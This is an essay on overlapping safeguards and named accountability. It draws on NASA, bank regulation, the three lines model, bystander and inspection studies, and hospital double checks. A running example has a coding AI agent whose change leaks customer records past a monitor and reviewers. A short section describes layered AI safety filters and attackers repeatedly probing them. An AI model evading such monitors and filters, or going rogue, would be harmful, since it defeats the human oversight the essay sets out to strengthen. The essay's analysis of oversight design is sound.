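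The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them, and NASA's top launch officials did not hear of the objection. Several levels of review had the authority to stop the launch, but NASA was under pressure to fly more often, and people at those levels had reason to fear a delay. After the accident, the agency feared another disaster more than a delay, and no shuttle flew for 32 months.

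Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1998) compares NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Politicians tell both agencies to prevent any serious accident without holding back important technology. When the FDA reviewed AIDS drugs, a needless delay could itself lead to deaths. Similarly, a software reviewer who wrongly rejects a security fix leaves customers exposed for longer, so adding another veto does not always make a system safer.

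### Peer oversight

Naumov and Tao treat it as a problem when two people are both responsible for an outcome, meaning that either could have prevented it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) makes this overlap a design requirement for harmful outcomes. A procedure has peer k-oversight if, for every harm, at least k agents could each have prevented it. An agent can be a person, a company or an AI system.

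The paper's main example has three lakes and six factories. The factories take turns, and each must dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes next to it. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four choose that lake. A single AI agent that decides for all six factories can save the fish by spreading the loads evenly, but if that agent malfunctions, nobody else can step in.

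Now suppose one agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. The first agent can protect the fish by sending one load to each lake. Only two of the remaining factories border any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads in total. The second agent can also protect the fish by sending one load to each lake. Even if the first agent has put two loads into one lake, which is the worst it can do, no lake gets more than three. The fish die only if both agents fail to do something that would have saved them.

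Under two-oversight, either of two agents can prevent a harm alone, so one can still prevent it if the other goes rogue. More generally, (k+1)-oversight guards against k rogue agents working together. This resembles separation of duty in information security, where different people must carry out the crucial steps of a process.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if dividing the decisions among any number of agents can achieve k-oversight, then dividing them among only k agents can too. They also show that splitting the six factories among three agents can give two-oversight, but by this measure the third agent adds nothing.

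The proof gives each decision point a rank, which is roughly the number of separate bad choices still needed to reach harm from there. One choice can lower the rank by at most one, and there is always an option that does not lower it. The proof assigns agent 1 to every point with rank 1, agent 2 to every point with rank 2, and so on up to k. A process that starts at rank k or higher must pass through all of these ranks to reach harm, so every agent must make a bad choice at its own rank. Any one agent can therefore prevent the harm by refusing to make that choice.

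Some procedures cannot have two-oversight. In a smaller version with three factories, where two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake, one bad choice by the second factory can make the fish's deaths unavoidable. No division of the decisions can fix that, so the company would have to change the process. Mohsen and Naumov give a fast algorithm that checks whether a suitable division exists and constructs one if it does.

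In the coding example, the reviewer and the approver provide two-oversight against leaks if each can recognise a leaky change and block it. If the company made the review advisory, creating an elected dictatorship, a single mistake by the approver would be enough to cause a leak. Under two-oversight, an investigator who wants to name one person can still do so by asking whose action removed the last chance to avoid the harm. Mohsen and Naumov point out that when people act in turn, at most one of them can have taken that action.

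This theorem, like Naumov and Tao's, does not account for how carefully anyone reads the code, so a reviewer who approves every change unread still counts towards two-oversight. Two AI agents that run on the same model also count, even if both would make the same mistake.

### Agents with their own aims

Landau's calculations assume that a component works equally well with or without a backup. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) drops that assumption. In Ting's model, a political leader decides how many agencies should handle the same task. The agencies have their own preferences and choose which policies to pursue or how much effort to make.

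Overlap helps a leader when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. According to Doran's summary, adding agencies that share the leader's aims may reduce reliability until there are many of them. Doran also reports that overlap improves overall reliability only when effort is a small burden on the agencies and each has a moderate chance of success. A leader who can take the task away from an agency may not need a second one.

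By this reasoning, a second check helps the software company most when the release approver earns a bonus for shipping quickly. If the approver already cares as much about customers' records as the company does, adding a second approver may mainly give the first a reason to be less careful.

If one attentive reviewer finds 70 per cent of faults, two independent reviewers can together find about as many by catching 45 per cent each, and three by catching about 33 per cent each. Social loafing would therefore have to cut each reviewer's success rate by more than a third before a pair did worse than one attentive reviewer. The margin is smaller if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

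### Layers in AI systems

Defence in depth has become common among AI developers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of research for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that developers use multiple safeguards because each technique has limitations, and illustrates the idea with Reason's Swiss cheese model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management. It describes systems in which developers train the model to behave safely, filter users' inputs and the model's outputs, and add further monitors.

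The 2026 report also finds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. One reason to expect this is that attackers can keep trying. If three independent layers together stop 97.3 per cent of attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, someone who makes 25 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal and look for wording that defeats every layer at once. A developer therefore also needs a layer that detects repeated attempts and blocks the account, since filters that check one message at a time don't limit how often an attacker can try.

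### Cost and delay

The oldest objection to overlap is that it wastes money. Doran cites a 2011 report in which Congress's auditors counted 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality and 80 to promote local economic development, and found more than a dozen agencies sharing responsibility for food safety. He attributes such overlap mostly to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each wanting its own programmes, and doubts that Congress usually creates it to make government more reliable. The economist Milton Friedman wanted to replace the many antipoverty programmes with a single cash payment.

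Overlapping safeguards can also burden the people who have to comply with them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that redundant bureaucracy was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors. A developer who has to explain the same change to three reviewers would face a similar burden.

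Landau's answer was that costs "may then be quite manageable", because reliability grows much faster than the number of components. The failure rate does fall quickly, but each extra layer has fewer failures left to prevent. Suppose the coding agent writes ten leaky changes a year and each reviewer costs $200,000. The first reviewer stops seven leaks, at about $29,000 each. The second stops another 2.1, at about $95,000 each, and the third stops 0.63, at about $317,000 each. The third is worth paying for only if a leak costs more than that, which could be true for a company that holds medical records but probably isn't for one that holds restaurant bookings.

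Overlap can also save money by revealing when a buyer is overpaying. Acquisition Talk argues that the Pentagon could not have known how much it was overpaying for rocket launches until SpaceX offered an alternative. The Pentagon had been paying more than $400 million per launch on average, while SpaceX's Falcon 9 could reach low orbit for under $100 million.

Delay is easier to reduce than cost. The monitor and the reviewer can examine a change at the same time, so the company waits only for the slower of the two. It can also reserve the full set of checks for changes that touch customers' records. Mohsen and Naumov suggest a similar next step for their theory, in which more agents would be able to prevent the most serious harms than minor ones.

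## The case for overlapping safeguards that each have an owner

A company can keep several safeguards against a serious harm and still name someone to answer for each one. People who favour this approach would also appoint one person to own the risk as a whole and an independent tester to check whether the arrangement works. The risk owner looks for harms that could get past all the safeguards, which the owner of a single safeguard has little reason to do. The company needs an independent tester because everyone else has an incentive to report that their own part is working.

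British regulators moved towards this position after the financial crisis of 2008. The Bank of England (2013) accepted that large organisations have to delegate tasks, but insisted that this should not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people. It also agreed with the aim of proposals to protect the staff who check on those senior people. Under these proposals, a bank could dismiss its head of risk, compliance or internal audit only with the agreement of its non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not run the bank.

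### The three lines model

Many companies already divide the work in a similar way, using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version, which dates from 2020. The board decides how much risk the organisation should take and delegates running it to managers. Operating managers, the "first line", deliver products or services and manage the risks that arise, including by running the controls. Risk and compliance staff, the "second line", give the first line expert help, monitor and challenge it, and report on whether the controls are adequate. Internal auditors, the "third line", assess the work of both groups and report to the board and management. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

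The three groups differ mainly in their independence. Operating managers stay responsible for managing risk even when the law makes the chief risk officer report directly to the board. In the IIA's view, risk and compliance staff are never fully independent because they take part in management's decisions. Internal auditors stay out of those decisions. The board hires and fires their chief and can meet the chief without managers present. If the auditors have recently run an activity, a qualified outsider has to assess it.

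These lines are not layers, because they could not each stop the same harm. An auditor who finds in March that reviewers skip long code changes may persuade the company to improve its reviews, but too late to stop a leak that shipped in February. The coding agent's monitor, code review and release approval could all belong to the first line. The model therefore helps a company assign and test its safeguards, but not decide how many it needs. The IIA also asks the three groups to work together so that there is no "unnecessary duplication, overlap, or gaps", and a manager who wants to save money could overlook the word "unnecessary" and cut overlap that is needed.

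Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, is more tolerant of duplication, arguing that when a risk could be catastrophic, an AI company should accept too much coverage rather than leave a gap. In Schuett's model, a research lead or product manager is responsible for the risks of a single project, and responsibility rises through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this top responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it. The chief risk officer, in the second line, is the single point of accountability for the risk management process. Outsiders might therefore call either the chief risk officer or the executive who answers for the risks themselves "the AI risk owner".

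Schuett would rather give AI risks to existing risk and audit teams than create new ones, since a separate AI risk team could itself diffuse responsibility. According to Schuett, a company's AI safety and ethics researchers rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and companies should generally not make them part of the second line, even though they seem to fit there. Internal auditors could hire red teams, which deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to learn whether the other two lines had overlooked a risk. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or smaller AI laboratories had adopted the three-lines model, although the big companies did have internal auditors.

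There is far more evidence that the model is popular than that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. But an audit may lower managers' perception of risk without reducing the risk itself. Schuett admits that the case for using the model in AI companies rests largely on plausibility.

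### The charge of false security

The harshest criticism of the model came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which also proposed what became Britain's Senior Managers Regime. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), it concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. Responsibilities had become blurred and accountability diluted, much of the checking was box-ticking, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the colleagues who brought in the money. The commission called executives' habit of blaming collective decisions the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects committed the murder together.

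The commission wanted banks to keep the model but separate its three lines properly, and to make particular non-executive directors personally responsible for protecting the independence of the people in charge of risk, compliance and audit. It was also wary of letting compliance staff help develop products, because they might then find it harder to judge those products independently, and front-line staff might feel absolved of responsibility. It therefore responded to diluted accountability by keeping the checkers and naming more owners, though it warned that reorganisation alone was very unlikely to prevent future failures.

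Defenders of the model blamed the way banks had used it. The British auditors' institute, in *Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors welcomes banking commission focus on accountability*, read the report as a criticism of banks for blurring the lines. The consultancy Oliver Wyman argued in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015) that financial firms had adopted the model half-heartedly and got poor results. This may well be true, but if defenders blame every failure on poor adoption, no failure can count against the model. *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) described the model's effectiveness as untested.

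Similar complaints have continued. People in finance told the magazine Enterprise Risk (2020) that front-line staff did not really think of themselves as the first line, and that the main difficulties arose in dealings between operating managers and risk staff. Schuett reports a related criticism, that risk staff may not realise they see only what the front line chooses to show them. Ten years after the parliamentary commission, FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) still listed "disputed accountabilities" and "excessive duplication" among the difficulties the model had contributed to.

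The IIA revised the model in 2020 and dropped the word "defence" from its name. According to Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), the word had suggested controlling and avoiding risk. During the consultation, Corporate Compliance Insights' *IIA sets exposure period for proposed updates to Three Lines of Defense* also reported criticism that the old version was too restrictive and could reinforce silos. The new version lets an organisation blend first-line and second-line roles, even in one person. That may help with silos, but it goes against the parliamentary commission's advice to keep the lines separate. Only internal audit still had to be independent, and the IIA's 2026 draft of another update brought even that into question. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an American association of company secretaries and lawyers, noted that the draft described auditors taking on some second-line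 work, and warned that they could end up reviewing their own work.

### Owners for the coding agent

The software company could divide ownership of its safeguards against data leaks like this:

| Person | Has to answer for | Needs the power to |
|---|---|---|
| Head of monitoring | Whether the monitor flags suspicious changes | Adjust the monitor and get its alerts read |
| Head of code review | Whether reviewers catch the faults they should | Reject changes and limit reviewers' workloads |
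| Release manager | Whether each version was fit to ship | Hold back or withdraw a version |
| Chief technology officer | Whether the chance of a leak is low enough overall | Add safeguards, fund them and overrule the other three |
| Head of internal audit | Whether the tests of all this are thorough | Inspect everything, plant faults and go straight to the board |

Now suppose the monitor detects on Monday that the agent's faster search page no longer checks which customer is asking. It raises an alert but rates it "low", because the monitoring team lowered the rating of all search-page alerts after a month of false alarms. The reviewer, who has not seen the alert, misses the fault. The release manager's screen shows only alerts rated "high", so the version ships on Tuesday. On Wednesday a customer rings to say they can see another customer's invoices.

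The release manager, who has to act on suspected leaks, withdraws the version within the hour. When the company asks what went wrong, the head of monitoring can show that the monitor raised an alert. The head of code review has to explain the reviewer's mistake, but if reviewers normally miss three faults in ten, one miss is not evidence of bad management. The release manager checked the screen as instructed. If nobody owned the risk as a whole, the inquiry might end there, because all three had done their jobs.

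The chief technology officer has to be accountable for the link between the monitor and the release approval. Lowering the ratings looked like routine cleanup to the monitoring team, but it stopped the release manager from seeing the alerts. The officer could now rule that no version ships while any alert about customer records is open, and make the release manager accountable for checking that each one has been resolved.

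The auditors could have found this problem before any customer did. Suppose they plant 20 leaks in a copy of the system filled with invented customers. The monitor flags 14 and the reviewers find 14. If the two miss leaks independently, together they should catch about 18, but the company stops only 15. The auditors examine the five that got through and find that both layers missed two and nobody read the alerts for the other three. A test of the monitor alone could not have revealed the unread alerts, because the monitor would have flagged 14 leaks whether or not anyone read its alerts.

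### Where the arrangement can fail

The missed alert fell between two owners' areas. Minard and Mellendorf, consultants at the firm Crowe, write in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* (2026) that the root cause of an AI failure is usually "a handoff everyone assumed someone else owned", though they give no figures. Dividing up ownership may make such gaps worse. The blogger 250bpm, in *Accountability sinks*, imagines a couple who stop quarrelling about the dishes by taking alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill during their week, the dishes pile up because the other doesn't feel responsible that week. The software company can give a handoff its own row in the responsibility chart only if it knows the handoff exists, so the risk owner has to be responsible for anything the chart leaves out.

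A risk owner without power over the layers cannot do that. Suppose the company had chosen its chief risk officer instead of its chief technology officer. That officer could report that the reviewers were overworked, but could not hire more of them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* similarly warns that central teams for responsible AI can end up with responsibility but without the authority they need to succeed. Managers in this position may look for ways to protect themselves. Oliver Wyman noticed that some managers, especially those under personal accountability rules, set up "assurance safety blanket" teams because they did not trust the wider system. Such a team might catch a fault, but its main purpose is to give the regulator evidence that the manager took care.

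An owner can also have too much power. The head of monitoring weakened the monitor without asking anybody, and the chief technology officer could remove the code review to meet a launch date. The company could let each owner strengthen a safeguard or stop a release alone, but require someone else's consent to weaken anything. The head of monitoring would need the chief technology officer's consent to lower the ratings, and the chief technology officer would need the board's consent to remove a layer. The parliamentary commission applied the same idea when it wanted non-executive directors to agree before a bank could dismiss its chief risk officer. However, it is hard to tell what counts as weakening. Engineers adjust alert ratings all the time, and if every adjustment needed the chief technology officer's consent, that consent would soon become a formality.

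Finally, the tester may become less independent, because auditors who advise on the monitor's design will later have to judge their own advice. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reports a related concern about American banking. Risk managers warn that internal auditors are taking the place of government supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

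### Finding a problem and responding to it

Some of the dispute over single ownership and overlap may disappear if companies treat finding a problem and responding to it as separate jobs. Only one checker has to notice a leak for the company to learn of it, so each additional independent checker helps. But once several people know about the leak, they face the volunteer's dilemma, in which each can leave the response to someone else, and adding people makes the problem worse.

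Combining the figures from the volunteer's dilemma and from code review shows how much this might matter. Suppose each person who looks at a change has a 70 per cent chance of spotting a leak, independently of the others, and tells the others if they find one. Suppose also that a person who holds up a release loses half as much by doing so as they gain from stopping the leak. In the last row of the table, one of the three has to act and always does.

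| Arrangement | Someone finds the leak | Someone then acts | Leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person looks and acts | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Three people look, and any of them may act | 97.3% | 64.6% | 62.9% |
| Three people look, and one of them must act | 97.3% | 100% | 97.3% |

Without a named person to act, three checkers do worse than one, but this result depends heavily on how unpleasant it is to act. If the burden of holding up a release is only a tenth of the benefit, three checkers stop about 94 per cent of leaks without a named person, and naming one adds little. A company that never punishes false alarms might therefore get much of the same improvement without appointing anyone.

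The named person may also be asleep or on a plane. If they are unavailable one time in ten, the company stops 87.6 per cent of leaks instead of 97.3. It can recover most of the difference with a deputy who takes over if the first person has not answered within, say, 15 minutes. If the deputy is also available nine times out of ten, independently of the first person, the figure rises to 96.3 per cent. The company then also has a backup for the response, but only one person at a time is responsible for acting.

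A company can make one person responsible for acting and still allow others to act. A reviewer who sees records leaking at midnight should be able to withdraw the release without finding the release manager first. Minard and Mellendorf worry that if everyone can say "stop", governance will block everything, so they advise companies to decide in advance "who can stop what and under what conditions". They suggest setting triggers for intervention, such as a privacy incident, and naming the people who can act on them.

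The hypothesis is that a company will stop more harm if several people check independently and one named person has to respond than if it gives both jobs to one person or leaves both to a group. The hypothesis would be false if people check so much less carefully when others are also checking that three of them find no more than one would alone. It would also be false if people stop reporting what they see once a colleague has the job of responding, or if groups respond just as reliably when nobody has that job.

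The two jobs are also hard to separate completely. A reviewer who notices an odd database query still has to decide whether to mention it, and may keep quiet for the same reasons people hesitate to stop a release. The company could make reviewers record every doubt, so that reporting is part of checking, but then the release manager may have to read hundreds of doubts to find one leak.

### The case against a single AI risk owner

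Some critics think no one person can own the whole risk. The philosopher Dennis Thompson described the underlying difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Many people also contribute to what an AI system does. One company trains a model, a second builds a coding agent on it, and a third uses the agent. At that third company, an employee writes the instruction and a reviewer approves the result.

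Thompson still thought individuals could be held responsible. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, because both leave too little room for judging what each person did. He preferred to ask how each official contributed, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This is a useful caution for supporters of risk owners. When the software company appoints the chief technology officer as risk owner, it decides who has to answer for a leak, but not who deserves the blame.

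Minard and Mellendorf go further and call it misguided to assign AI risk to a single owner. They argue that AI risk changes with the system, the data and the use, and that a company may name an owner while nobody has actual control. They would make the business unit answer for whether a use of AI is appropriate, the technology team for monitoring it, the lawyers or compliance staff for fairness and regulation, and the risk team for tracking incidents. They also want a responsibility chart that covers each category of AI risk. So they accept named owners for the parts, and differ from the combined position mainly in putting a working group from several departments, with authority to intervene, at the top.

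Their own evidence is a reason to doubt that a group is enough. They quote a complaint from a webinar with financial firms: "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." The members of a working group could be just as reluctant unless one of them has to make the decision.

Other specialists prefer a mixture of central and local management. *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether one function should manage responsible AI centrally. Half agreed, but 11 of the 12 gave answers that combined the two approaches. Many of them wanted a central team to be accountable while the people who build and use AI do the work. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership argued that a single route of control works badly for complex projects, and that each unit should have a role that fits its expertise. The opinions of 12 experts can't show which approach works,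 and making a whole team accountable still leaves open who answers for its mistakes.

Another possibility is to hold the organisation responsible. Customers whose records have leaked mainly want compensation and the problem fixed, and may not care which manager was in charge. The company can pay them, and it will still be there after the manager has left. It can also have a risk owner who answers to the board, while the company answers to its customers. The Bank of England likewise assigned key risks to individuals but expected some decisions to remain with a bank's whole board.

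The critics' argument is hardest to answer when a risk extends beyond one company. If a fault lies in a model that another firm supplies, the chief technology officer can restrict the coding agent, stop using it or add another safeguard, but cannot repair the model. If a thousand companies use the same model and each accepts a small chance of a leak, each risk owner may have judged correctly, but none is accountable for the combined risk. Only the model's developer or a regulator could take on that responsibility.

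## Do people check less carefully when someone else checks too?

Overlapping safeguards are worth having only if the people who run them keep checking when they know others are checking too. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, first with witnesses to emergencies and later with pairs of inspectors. In most of this research, individuals do less when others are involved. Two people together can still do better than one if the second contributes more than the first person's reduced effort takes away.

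### Bystanders in emergencies

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 people had watched without helping. Later work has questioned those reports, but they prompted an experiment. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, placed each student alone in a small room, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out whether anyone else was responding. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and alert an assistant in the corridor, and ended the experiment after six minutes.

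| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Reported the seizure before the victim was cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person in such a group would have reported it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to act when others seemed to be listening. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do. When the researchers asked about the other listeners, students said they had known others were listening but that this hadn't affected what they did. Reviewers may also sincerely but wrongly tell a manager that they don't rely on each other.

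The last column of the table uses a formula that Darley and Latané give in a footnote. If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five bystanders this is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, so the victim was about as likely to get help from five bystanders as from one, but had to wait longer. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had acted, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. These numbers are rough, since one student acting differently in a group of 13 changes the result by eight percentage points. They are more favourable to groups than the volunteer's dilemma, in which the chance that nobody acts rises as the group grows.

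The effect of having more bystanders depends on whether they can see or talk to each other. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) re-examined a 1981 review, by Latané and a colleague, of more than 50 studies and corrected a small arithmetical error. When bystanders knew about each other but could not see or talk to each other, a victim had an 89 per cent chance of getting help from a group and an 82 per cent chance from one person. Larger groups of this kind were safer still. When bystanders could see or talk to each other, larger groups were no safer than small ones, and in one of the analyses a victim was better off with a single bystander. This is probably because people who see others do nothing may decide that nothing is wrong, or worry about looking foolish if they alone react. A software company might therefore do better to send an urgent alert to three people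 separately than to post it in a chat channel where everyone can see that nobody has replied.

The finding that an individual is less likely to help when others are present has held up well. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when the helper risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt.

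The British Psychological Society reports that participants in an earlier experiment by Fischer saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those who sat with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Most warning signs in AI oversight are more like the case with the small man, because they seem harmless. A strange database query, for example, isn't frightening, and a reviewer can easily think of an innocent explanation for it.

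Outside the laboratory, someone usually steps in during a public conflict. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10 per cent. But on average 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most did nothing even though someone usually helped. The footage cannot show whether they would have acted if they had been alone.

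A company that wants someone to report a leak cares mainly about the chance that at least one person will. If it wants a second reviewer to add protection, it has to care how much effort each reviewer makes. Like the volunteer's dilemma, the bystander experiments leave out the hardest part of a reviewer's job, which is noticing the problem, because nobody in the experiments could miss the emergency.

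### Two people watching the same machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin, studied how carefully people check automation. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated control room of a chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Each participant had to order chemicals, change the coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. For each of 144 diagnoses, they could open the raw readings and check whether the system was right. Some participants worked alone. The researchers told the others that a crewmate was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

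People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while people with a crewmate checked only 85. Pairs reached 125 when every diagnosis checked by at least one member was counted. Their lead over people working alone was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. That may be too pessimistic, because an experiment with 36 people could easily fail to detect a real gain of 13 checks. But the trend was unfavourable to pairs, whose members checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. Most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes.

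The automated system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the researchers could count checks but not missed failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did.

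Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had found something similar in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, where the prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing. This is encouraging because the remedy takes little effort. In the 2018 experiments, people only had to expect feedback, not receive it during the task. The usual explanation is that people loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, which a company can address by recording each reviewer's findings separately. It is unclear whether the expectation would keep working for years, or if the feedback never came.

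### One check after another

Code review and release approval happen in sequence, which changes the incentives. The second checker may see what the first found and rely on it. The first may expect someone else to correct any mistakes, but also knows that a colleague will see the work. A company can avoid some of these effects by blinding the second check, which means hiding the first checker's result until the second has finished.

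In 2022, Cymek and Manzey ran two experiments comparing blinded and unblinded second checks, using a quality-control task that participants did alongside other work. When the second check was blinded, neither checker reduced their effort. When second checkers could see the ratings of a very reliable first checker, they verified far less, and they did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

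Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether this also happens when people have nothing else to do, using a task that resembles reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which they had to tell apart from the letter F. They could sharpen only a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, which let the computer record how much of each image they examined and for how long. The images contained 36 targets in total, and a coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

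In the blinded experiment, with 60 participants, people in pairs searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent. Two people searching independently, each as good as the solo inspectors, would have found about 64 per cent between them, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs also raised more false alarms, three per pair against 1.6 per person working alone, though both numbers are small for 320 images.

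In the unblinded experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images and absent for the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. That gap may be as much because first inspectors worked harder, since a partner would see their marks, as because second inspectors eased off.

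When the marks stopped, second inspectors found 34 per cent of the remaining targets and people working alone found 36 per cent. First inspectors found 44 per cent, and pairs found 67 per cent between them. So the unblinded pairs did almost as well as the blinded ones. This result is compatible with the stronger loafing in the 2022 experiment. Cymek suggests that people rely on a colleague more when other work competes for their attention. Most code reviewers are in that position.

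The first checker's reliability also matters. Cymek recounts a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable. In another study, on finding flaws in copper components, researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced. The colleague found only 66 per cent of the flaws, and those inspectors searched as well as the rest. People seem to respond more to the mistakes they see than to what they are told about a colleague's experience. The second check may therefore be weakest when the first checker is most reliable, even though its purpose is to catch that checker's rare mistakes.

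Evidence from real screening programmes is mixed on whether a second radiologist helps. Some of the studies Cymek reviews found that a second radiologist detected slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the gain. In a Dutch comparison, blinded second readings detected marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured how much effort each radiologist put in, so they cannot show whether loafing explains the modest gains.

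### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have relied on double checks for decades, especially for children, whose doses depend on their weight. In principle, these checks are independent, meaning that one nurse prepares a dose and a second works out separately whether it is the right drug and amount for the right patient. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second some of the answer, for example by asking "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The second nurse is then more likely to see morphine 5mg, even if the drug or dose is wrong.

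Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know about the checks then compared the doses with the patients' records to identify errors.

| Doses for which hospital policy required a double check | Number | Share |
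|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always double-checked when the policy required it, but very rarely in the way that is supposed to make double-checking work. Where a double check was compulsory, the odds of an error were only 11 per cent lower with one than without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction in the odds to a 21 per cent increase. The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

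Results were better when nurses chose to double-check. They did so for about a quarter of the 1,577 doses that did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. This may be because a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a specific doubt, so both nurses know what to look for, or because careful nurses make fewer errors and also ask for more checks. Westbrook and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they did not assign checks at random. They also observed only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped. Their study is strong evidence that requiring double checks in hospitals seldom produces independent ones, but weaker evidence about what a primed check achieves.

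Other research shows how easily a double check can be reduced to a signature. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* covers 16 hospital trusts in England, including one where managers and nurses disagreed about what the second signature meant. Under the policy, it was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. If people relied on the signature to cover the pump settings when nobody had checked them, the hospital had one fewer safeguard than its paperwork showed.

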